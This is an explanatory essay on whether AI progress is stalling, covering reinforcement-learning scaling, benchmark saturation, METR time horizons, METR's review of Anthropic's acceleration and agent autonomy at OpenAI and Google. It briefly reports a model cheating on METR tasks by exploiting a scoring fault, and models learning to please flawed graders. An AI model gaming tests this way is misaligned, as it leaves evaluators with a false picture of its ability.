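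Lucky guesses could have produced this result, since a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. To check, the researchers read the answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. In one set of 25, the starting model had given at least one sound line of reasoning for 24. The researchers also found that distillation, which trains a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, improved the small model's score at every number of attempts. Distillation does seem to add abilities, but it requires a stronger model.

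The gains from reinforcement learning are still useful despite these results. Someone who receives 128 different answers to a question has to find the correct one, so a model that gives it nine times out of ten is far more useful than one that gives it twice in a hundred. But if reinforcement learning only makes a model reliable at what it can already do occasionally, it can improve each pretrained model only so far before the gains plateau.

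A month later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported the opposite result in a paper on a method called ProRL. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, with measures to keep the training stable and the answers varied. The trained model found solution strategies beyond those of the starting model. Longer training may explain the difference from Yue's results. The choice of tasks also matters, because a weak model has more room to improve on problems it almost never solves.

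In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain how new abilities could arise from old ones as gains on each step multiply over a long problem. If training raises the success rate per step from 30 to 70 per cent, the success rate on a five-step problem rises from 0.24 to 17 per cent. To test this, they invented algebraic systems that no training text could contain, trained models only on single operations, and tested them on problems that required two to five. Success on these longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates for the individual steps. Some skills got worse during training, because the algorithm maximises the average reward, which can rise even when performance on some kinds of problem falls.

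Wang and colleagues call this a new ability because the starting model appears unable to solve the problem in 128 attempts. But a model with a 0.24 per cent success rate would produce at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts about 92 per cent of the time, so by Yue's measure the starting model already had the ability. Much of the dispute is about how many attempts to allow. For long tasks, the distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one matters little in practice. A model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time would need about 29 billion attempts on average to solve a 20-step problem, while one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would succeed in more than a third of its attempts. A developer who achieved that improvement would have a model that could solve problems the starting model could not solve with any realistic amount of sampling.

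Experiments from October 2026 suggest that both sides had observed real effects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most commonly, training improved scores on one attempt but lowered them on 1,024, as Yue had found. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the starting model rarely solved, one of the trained models improved from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent on 1,024. The researchers also sorted that model's answers by solution strategy. It used fewer strategies per question than the starting model, but 12.7 per cent of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. Since 16 answers are a small sample, some of these strategies were probably rare in the starting model rather than new. The researchers also prove, for a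 simplified model, that shifting probability among existing strategies is enough to produce either pattern of scores.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a similar middle position as the current consensus, in which reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent on problems it can already solve but may bring out new behaviour on problems just beyond its reach. Developers could use this to keep extending what a model can do, by training it on harder problems as it improves. The experiments so far used small models and short training runs by commercial standards, and they do not establish how far this can go.

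### The S-shaped curve

Even if reinforcement learning does add abilities, its returns may shrink. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) measuring how a model's success rate grows with training compute. The curve rises slowly, then steeply, and finally levels off:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the model's success rate on problems held back from training, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R0 is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

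The best training method in the study had a ceiling of 0.61. Suppose the model starts at 0.20 and B is 2. When compute reaches Cmid, the success rate is about 0.41. Doubling the compute raises it to 0.53, a second doubling to 0.59 and a third to 0.60. The third doubling takes four times as much additional compute as the first but adds less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for the first. The researchers also used the formula to forecast results. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and the next 50,000 closely followed the predicted curve.

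Some flattening is unavoidable because no success rate can exceed 100 per cent. That limit does not explain a ceiling of 0.61, which applies only to one model trained on one set of problems with one method. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise numbers in the model's final layer. Longer reasoning and larger batches of problems also raised it. A bigger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning. Any single run will therefore level off, but a developer can start another with a better method or a better model. Progress depends on whether developers keep finding such improvements, which the formula cannot predict.

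Better pretraining may make reinforcement learning more productive. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on chess, where they could control both pretraining and reinforcement learning. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would perform after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining data also improved faster. If the same is true of language, the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 should have made its reinforcement learning more productive. The first two premises of the pessimistic case would then be linked, because a stall in pretraining would also weaken post-training.

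Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports no levelling off in training. It describes steady gains with the logarithm of the number of training steps, whether the model had one attempt at a problem or 16. Meta takes this as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. Sixteen attempts are too few to settle that, since Yue's starting models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with their trained versions.

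Gains that follow a straight line over a limited range can also level off later. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the first 200 steps of two runs and found the two fits almost indistinguishable. By step 350, the run on mathematics alone had stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code had begun to level off. A company's chart of smooth gains is therefore weak evidence about what the next tenfold increase in compute will bring.

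### The price of each gain

Ord thinks the next increases in compute will soon be unaffordable. He relies mainly on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, one for training compute and one for inference compute. On the AIME, 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times the compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The line for training compute is half as steep, so Ord concludes that going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times the training compute. A later chart of o1 and o3 fits this estimate, showing a rise from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

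Such increases initially added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of it. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in one of its early reasoning models. If reinforcement learning accounts for 1 per cent of training compute, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by about 9 per cent. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning after GPT-5, after which gains from this source would no longer come from small increases in total compute.

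He also estimates that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, which is infeasible. This figure is much less certain because it combines the slopes of the o1 charts with older estimates of how inference compute substitutes for training compute, one of which comes from board games.

If further training becomes too expensive, developers are left with longer reasoning, which users pay for with every question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but disputes that the cost will last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive,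 so the total price fell only to about a third over those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

At that rate, prices would fall enough in about one and a half to two years to offset a thirtyfold increase in reasoning length. However, part of the fall comes from training small models to imitate large ones, and Epoch AI warns that such models do better on benchmarks than in general use. Developers can also make models reason more concisely. Meta found that when it penalised long reasoning during training, Muse Spark learned to solve the problems on some tests with far fewer tokens.

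Epoch AI's figures measure how fast an existing ability becomes cheaper, while Ord is concerned with the cost of reaching the next one, so both can be right. The most capable models may remain expensive to run on the hardest tasks even as last year's abilities become cheap, which would slow the spread of new abilities more than their development.

Epoch AI also objects that Ord had to estimate his slopes from a few points on charts without full scales, and that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it cost so little. In Khatri's experiments, the best method improved more than twice as fast as a common older one, though the experiments used much less compute than OpenAI did. Epoch AI also thinks reinforcement learning made some tasks possible that earlier models could not have done with any amount of extra reasoning. These arguments make the figure of 10,000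 an unreliable guide to later models, but developers still can no longer multiply the reinforcement learning budget without greatly increasing the total.

### Tasks without a clear answer

These results come mainly from tasks that a machine can mark. No program can check whether a legal strategy is wise or a short story is good, so the simple reward of 1 or 0 isn't available. *SARL* (2026) describes this dependence on checkable answers as a bottleneck and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead. Developers can also have a second model grade the answers against a list of criteria. But the model in training may then learn to write whatever the grader scores highly, even where the grader is wrong, and it can find more of these errors the longer it trains.

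Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that some tasks have a lower ceiling than others for any model, however large. He defines the ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the desired output that the input resolves. The ceiling is 100 per cent for a formal proof or a fully specified program, because the problem determines what counts as correct. It is lower for a factual question with missing context, though a search tool could supply that context. For creative writing, some uncertainty always remains because readers want different things. Majumdar finds that published scores fit this account, since the leading models are close to the maximum on mathematics benchmarks where they score about the same, but have clustered well below it on most writing benchmarks.

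This limit restricts how well any writer, human or model, can match the taste of an unknown reader. It doesn't prevent models from writing better than they do now. Their scores on writing benchmarks could also be low simply because developers have put more effort into skills they can train automatically.

Gains on checkable tasks might still carry over to other work, for example if practice in mathematics makes a model more careful in general. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that training two models on the same mathematics problems reliably improved their mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved programming without improving results across all tasks. Meta reports steady gains on tasks that Muse Spark had not seen in training, but does not specify in its announcement how different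 they were from the training tasks.

Cheng's models were small and learned from one or two subjects. According to Epoch AI, much of the industry's effort since o3 has gone into extending reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code, and this broader training may transfer better. Most of the tests outside mathematics also had definite answers, so even a consistent improvement on them would be weak evidence that models had become better at giving advice, exercising judgement or choosing a research question. Marcus's prediction that the gains would stay within checkable subjects is therefore still open. If he is right, models could keep improving at mathematics and software, where much of the industry's own work lies, while making little progress in subjects where answers are hard to check.

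## How the speed of progress is measured

Researchers measure the speed of AI progress almost entirely with tasks that a computer can grade. Even in mathematics and programming, a benchmark stops measuring progress once models do well on it, and the resulting chart looks just as it would if AI progress had plateaued.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, this now happens almost as soon as a benchmark appears. Researchers then write a harder one, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so nobody can track long-term progress across both.

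An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that the capability of the best model, C, rises by exactly 15 points every year, and that its score on a benchmark of difficulty D follows this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.15 × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The same steady progress produces these scores on an easier and a harder benchmark:

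| Year | Capability | Benchmark of difficulty 140 | Benchmark of difficulty 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 140 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 155 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 170 | 99% | 50% |
| 4 | 185 | 99.9% | 90% |

On the easier benchmark, the yearly gain drops from 40 percentage points to 8 and then to 1. On the harder one, the score barely changes at first and then rises sharply. Someone who looked at only one benchmark in year 3 would report either a plateau or a breakthrough, depending on which one they chose.

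A flat score is evidence of a plateau only if the best models are stuck well below the maximum. Faulty questions make this harder to judge because they lower the score that even a perfect model could reach. High scores can also mislead. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018, language models had beaten humans on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

### Exponential growth and S-curves

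Some people who accept that capability has grown exponentially so far expect it to level off in an S-curve, as success rates did in Khatri's training runs. Past data can't show whether they are right, because an exponential curve and an S-curve are almost identical until the S-curve begins to flatten.

Suppose models can complete one-hour tasks today and this length doubles every four months. If there is a ceiling of K hours, a standard S-curve gives a task length of K / (1 + (K − 1)/2^n) hours after n four-month periods.

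| Time | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 2 years | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 3 years | 512 | 339 | 84 |
| 4 years | 4,096 | 804 | 98 |

After one year, even the curve with the lowest ceiling is less than 7 per cent below the exponential, a difference too small for any existing measure of AI capability to detect. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the gap is only 6 per cent after two years but a third after three. A rising trend therefore can't rule out a plateau in 2028. Predicting that date requires other evidence, such as a coming shortage of text or money, because the fact that exponential growth must end doesn't show when it will.

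In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the rate of AI progress had changed. It fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that bends upwards, to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data held back from the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. This kind of test cannot detect a plateau that has not yet begun.

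### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index (ECI) to work around benchmark saturation. Much like the invented example in reverse, the method starts with the published scores of many models on many benchmarks and estimates the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties that best explain them. If one model scores 90 per cent on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another, the estimated difficulty of the second is much higher, by 30 points in the example. Two models that share no benchmark can still be placed on the same scale if other models' scores link the benchmarks they took.

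Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a model with 165 points isn't 10 per cent more capable than GPT-5. The index also omits anything its benchmarks don't measure, including the cost of the answers and most work whose quality is a matter of opinion. If developers improved their models only at mathematics and code, the index would still go up, because many of its benchmarks test those subjects. When most benchmarks are nearly saturated, the best models' scores depend on the few that are not.

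The highest score on Epoch AI's index was 142 in December 2024, for o1, and 150 in August 2025, for GPT-5. By September 2026 it was 167, for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship. The last gain equals about 16 points a year. That is on or slightly above the trend since 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 to 15 points a year. Before April 2024, the index rose about half as fast. On this measure, progress sped up in 2024 and has been steady since, with no sign of a plateau.

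Steady progress on the ECI can mean rapid change in what models can do. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam reports that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points went with a doubling in the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time. At 15 points a year, that length doubles every four months. The same progress is linear in ECI points but exponential in task length, so claims that AI is "accelerating" mean little unless the speaker names the scale.

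### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that the original study used 170 tasks and 13 models from 2019 to 2025. The easiest tasks were single steps that take a software developer a few seconds, and the hardest were problems on which experts need a full working day to make progress. METR timed people on the tasks, had the models attempt the same ones, and fitted a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half.

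The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. A curve through those two points implies a success rate of about 96 per cent on one-minute tasks and 33 per cent on 16-hour tasks. Because the curve falls gradually, small changes in success rate change the horizon a lot. If the model had succeeded on 60 per cent of tasks of nearly five hours instead of 50 per cent, its 50 per cent horizon would have been about twice as long. METR's margin of error for the model extended beyond 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited test data.

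In the original study, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR revised the test in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. The essay *METR Time Horizons* calculated from the revised data that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Like Ord, it predicted that the pace would drop again, and it expected this in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The ECI showed no such drop up to September 2026.

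METR's own time-horizon test is in effect saturated, so it can no longer show whether the prediction is right. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model that it tested in March 2026. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable because the test has too few tasks of that length. If there were ten such tasks, one lucky success would raise the success rate on them by 10 percentage points, enough to double the horizon of a model with a success curve like Opus 4.5's.

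The results had become fragile by June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model sometimes cheated, passing a task without doing it as intended, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. The horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. With a curve like that of Opus 4.5, such a jump requires the success rate on 11-hour tasks to rise from 50 to about 87 per cent. The low figure is accurate only if the model could never have solved those tasks honestly, and the high one only if cheating counts as skill. METR considers neither figure robust.

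For newer models, forecasters have turned to indirect estimates. Naam cites one by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's version of the ECI to infer that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own. His estimate assumes that the old relation between index points and task length still holds in a range where nobody has measured it.

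Even a precise horizon would leave out much of ordinary work. METR's tasks are tidier than most real ones, which may involve unclear goals, strategic decisions or other people. The human completion times come from people with general programming skill. Naam reports that a specialist in the field might finish up to ten times faster, and that inside OpenAI and Google, models reliably complete only tasks far shorter than the horizon suggests.

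In July 2026 METR proposed an alternative measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget up to which an AI model achieves a given improvement more cheaply than people do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent cost them about $2,500 in working time. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two achieved real gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and the estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. This kind of measure has no maximum score, but a single contest in which people had already heavily optimised the training is a narrow basis for a general claim. Naam mentions a further METR report on better benchmarks, published in November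 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public measures mainly cover released models. A METR team gained insight into unreleased ones by studying Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The material included benchmark scores, training compute, staffing figures, surveys and about 15 interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent models, known only by code names, that finished training between July and October.

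METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

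The confidence interval reflects only chance variation under a single method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other laboratories' models. Even the lowest figure means that progress was slightly faster than before. But the 1.9 estimate covers only one company, so 1.4 is probably more relevant to whether AI as a whole is stagnating.

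METR warns that the AECI may overstate the real improvement because it concentrates on tasks with verifiable answers. A doubling on such tasks is compatible with slow progress everywhere else, as Marcus would expect.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

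The unpublished evidence may well point to a strong acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated how much progress was speeding up. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and stood to gain from a story of rapid progress. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team members disagreed with one another.

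METR found no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress within 12 months. This conflicts with the AI100 panel's view that the industry is running into constraints. It is also METR's least certain finding, since the team changed its mind several times as it got more information and says it is not confident. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. The report is much stronger evidence that Anthropic's progress had not stalled by October 2026 than that it won't stall in 2027.

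### Public models and catching up

The acceleration is harder to see in released models alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the public data could also mean that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, but Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about 1 point above it. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out this explanation. The technical report for Haiku 5.5, another Anthropic model, had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

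Mixing released and unreleased models can make progress appear to accelerate. If analysts dated older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, say three months before release, the final year would appear to contain 15 months of progress. Progress would seem to have sped up by 1.25 times even if the pace had not changed.

Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Suppose the industry's best models improve by 15 points a year, and a company that has stayed 8 points behind them catches up within a year. It gains 23 points that year, about 1.5 times its earlier rate, although the frontier has moved no faster than before. METR acknowledges the related problem that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Catching up would help explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included,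 and why the ECI stayed close to its old trend in 2026.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the causes simply add up, then without that help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. In its July proposal for the expenditure horizon, METR (2026) had explained that AI's share of progress is difficult to estimate because researchers also have to estimate the shares of human work and training compute, and can do so only after the gains have appeared in a finished model.

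An acceleration on this scale would require an enormous increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) estimated the size of that increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra worked at METR but had neither taken part in the project nor seen the unredacted report. Capability improves through more training compute and better methods. If both had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights these two equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because new ideas become harder to find.

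In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because individual productivity is not the same as a company's progress.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff put the gain from Mythos at about four times. Todd doubted this figure in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, partly because a METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the true increase at about 1.6 times. In Cotra's simple model, that would speed up overall progress by only about 13 per cent. Either AI's contribution grew very quickly between spring and October, or something else caused more of the acceleration than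 METR believes.

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that a faster increase in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because an AI company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data. Imas, whom Patel introduces in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* as Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago, doesn't think that AI is stagnating. In September 2026, Moll and Imas wrote in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in capabilities was already happening, and doubted only that economic growth would reach 10 per cent a year in the next 10 to 15 years.

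The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic's progress has sped up mainly because of higher spending, the pace should fall back once spending grows more slowly. If the main cause is the use of AI in development, each better model could speed up the development of the next, even if spending grows no faster than before.

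## Low autonomy on real work

How much an AI company gains from using its own models depends partly on how often its researchers have to step in. Autonomy is a model's ability to finish a task after receiving instructions, without anyone correcting it or taking over. Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks, completes 30 by itself and finishes another 40 after someone points out a mistake. Its success rate is 70 per cent when a researcher supervises it, but only 30 per cent when it runs overnight alone.

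The sceptics' best evidence of low autonomy comes from the companies that build the models. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how often agents complete the tasks that company employees assign.

### OpenAI's data on its own researchers

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 and an update under the same main title on 18 November. The tasks are real requests to coding agents from OpenAI's research staff, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

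For the September figures, OpenAI had an AI agent classify each task as a success or failure when it could find evidence of the outcome. The company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. To sort the tasks by difficulty, it used estimates of how long a person would need, whereas METR timed people doing the tasks in its test.

These choices could make the agents look better than they are. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes many open-ended requests, which are the hardest to check. An AI judge may also accept work that only looks finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take a lot of human work to correct.

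From January to July, success rates rose at most difficulty levels, but the agents still needed a great deal of steering. In the six months before the September post, more than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

According to the November update, the estimated success rate for agents working without help rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with others from TechRadar and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

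| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The last row shows that a task can be hard to hand over to a model even when a machine can easily check the result. This is surprising if one expects models to do best on such tasks. Code for running models either works or doesn't, and its speed is easy to measure. But it also has to fit into a large existing system, and these tasks may be longer than the others.

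Differences this large also make the overall trend hard to interpret. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers changed what they delegated, so better choices of task may explain part of the rise. For example, if they delegated only monitoring and code for serving models, at the success rates in the table, increasing monitoring from 40 to 60 per cent of the tasks would raise the overall rate from 47 to 57 per cent without any improvement in the models. The trend could also understate improvement, because OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before.

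### Naam's figure of 16 minutes

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam used both companies' data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, which he puts at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. By his calculation, estimates that convert index scores into METR's time horizon are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, which implies estimates of almost nine hours and just over six.

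As a rough check, one can fit the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two headline success rates for October, placing each band of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes). The curve gives a success rate of 50 per cent for tasks of 2 hours 13 minutes and 80 per cent for tasks of 16 minutes.

The rough check matches Naam's number more closely than its method justifies. He raised his figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, but the check doesn't allow for these. It also extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two bands. Still, it shows his estimate has the right order of magnitude. His figure for Google comes from a chart that covers only one period, so it cannot show a trend.

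The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark estimate. Naam reports that METR measured an 80 per cent horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. The factor of 33 comes from extrapolating the relation between index scores and task length beyond that measurement. Even a factor of 15 would mislead anyone who takes a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can leave to an agent.

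Google's own safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It says that some parts of the work are becoming automated but that people remain involved.

### Whether the horizon is growing

Naam's more important claim is that real-world performance is falling further behind the forecasts. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Applying the rough check to the March figures as well gives the following estimates:

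| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam is right about the horizon at an 80 per cent success rate, but at 50 per cent it grew almost as fast as on benchmarks, where it doubles about every four months. The results differ because agents improved most on the longer tasks. Their success rate nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours and doubled on those of two to four hours, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length.

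One likely reason is that some tasks fail because of problems that have little to do with their length. If 15 per cent of requests are too unclear or faulty for anyone to complete, an agent has to succeed on 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. If the share is 25 per cent, no agent can reach 80 per cent on tasks of any length. The 80 per cent horizon therefore depends heavily on the share of such requests. In the rough check for October, it would rise from 16 to 26 minutes if a tenth of the requests were impossible, and to 44 minutes if a fifth were.

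Naam writes that allowing for this uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions much. But a slowly growing 80 per cent horizon may reflect the requests as much as the models. A fairer test would compare the agents with human colleagues who received the same instructions and could not ask questions. The low figure is still the relevant one for a manager who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, whatever the cause.

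The two growth rates give very different forecasts. Getting from 16 minutes to the nearly nine hours that the index scores suggest would take about five doublings, which is roughly two years at one doubling every five months, or almost eight years at one every 19 months. If the faster rate held, low autonomy would be a temporary weakness rather than a structural one. Seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, are not enough to determine which rate will last.

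### What could explain the gap

Part of the gap may come from different ways of measuring human time. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a specialist who works ten times as fast as METR's reference workers, a 16-minute task would take one of those workers 2 hours 40 minutes. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to about threefold, or around seven months of progress at the benchmark rate. A gap of that size would not imply a lasting limit. But if the estimates assume an ordinary programmer, differences in human speed explain little of the gap.

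Vague instructions are a more serious problem, because a good employee can often work out what they mean. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a programming benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition says that in its experience models struggle to infer what the user wants, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term consequences of their changes, so people have to intervene. The benchmark's graders score each solution against a list of criteria and give it zero if it fails an essential one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 per cent. On the previous version, which had smaller tasks and lower standards, they had scored 54.6 and 53.3 per cent.

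Developers may reduce this weakness by training agents to ask clarifying questions before they start. That would help users, although a strict count of human interventions might include the user's answers. Training an agent to guess an unstated wish correctly is harder, because no program can check the guess. The problem could therefore last as long as reinforcement learning depends on answers that a program can check.

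The choice of tasks could raise or lower OpenAI's figures. Researchers lose little time if an agent fails, so they can give it tasks they expect to be difficult, which would lower the success rate. They may also keep the most difficult work for themselves, in which case the agents would succeed less often on the whole job than the figures suggest. Both effects reflect how people use the agents, not a limit on what the agents can learn to do.

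Missing context is the explanation that best supports the sceptics. A researcher who has worked on a project for a year knows why the team rejected an earlier design and which test results to distrust. A benchmark task contains almost everything a newcomer needs, but a request from a colleague usually doesn't. If people have written this knowledge down, giving agents access to the documents should raise their success rate even without a better model. But some knowledge comes only from doing the job. If models cannot learn from experience as people do, longer training on self-contained tasks will leave them without much of it.

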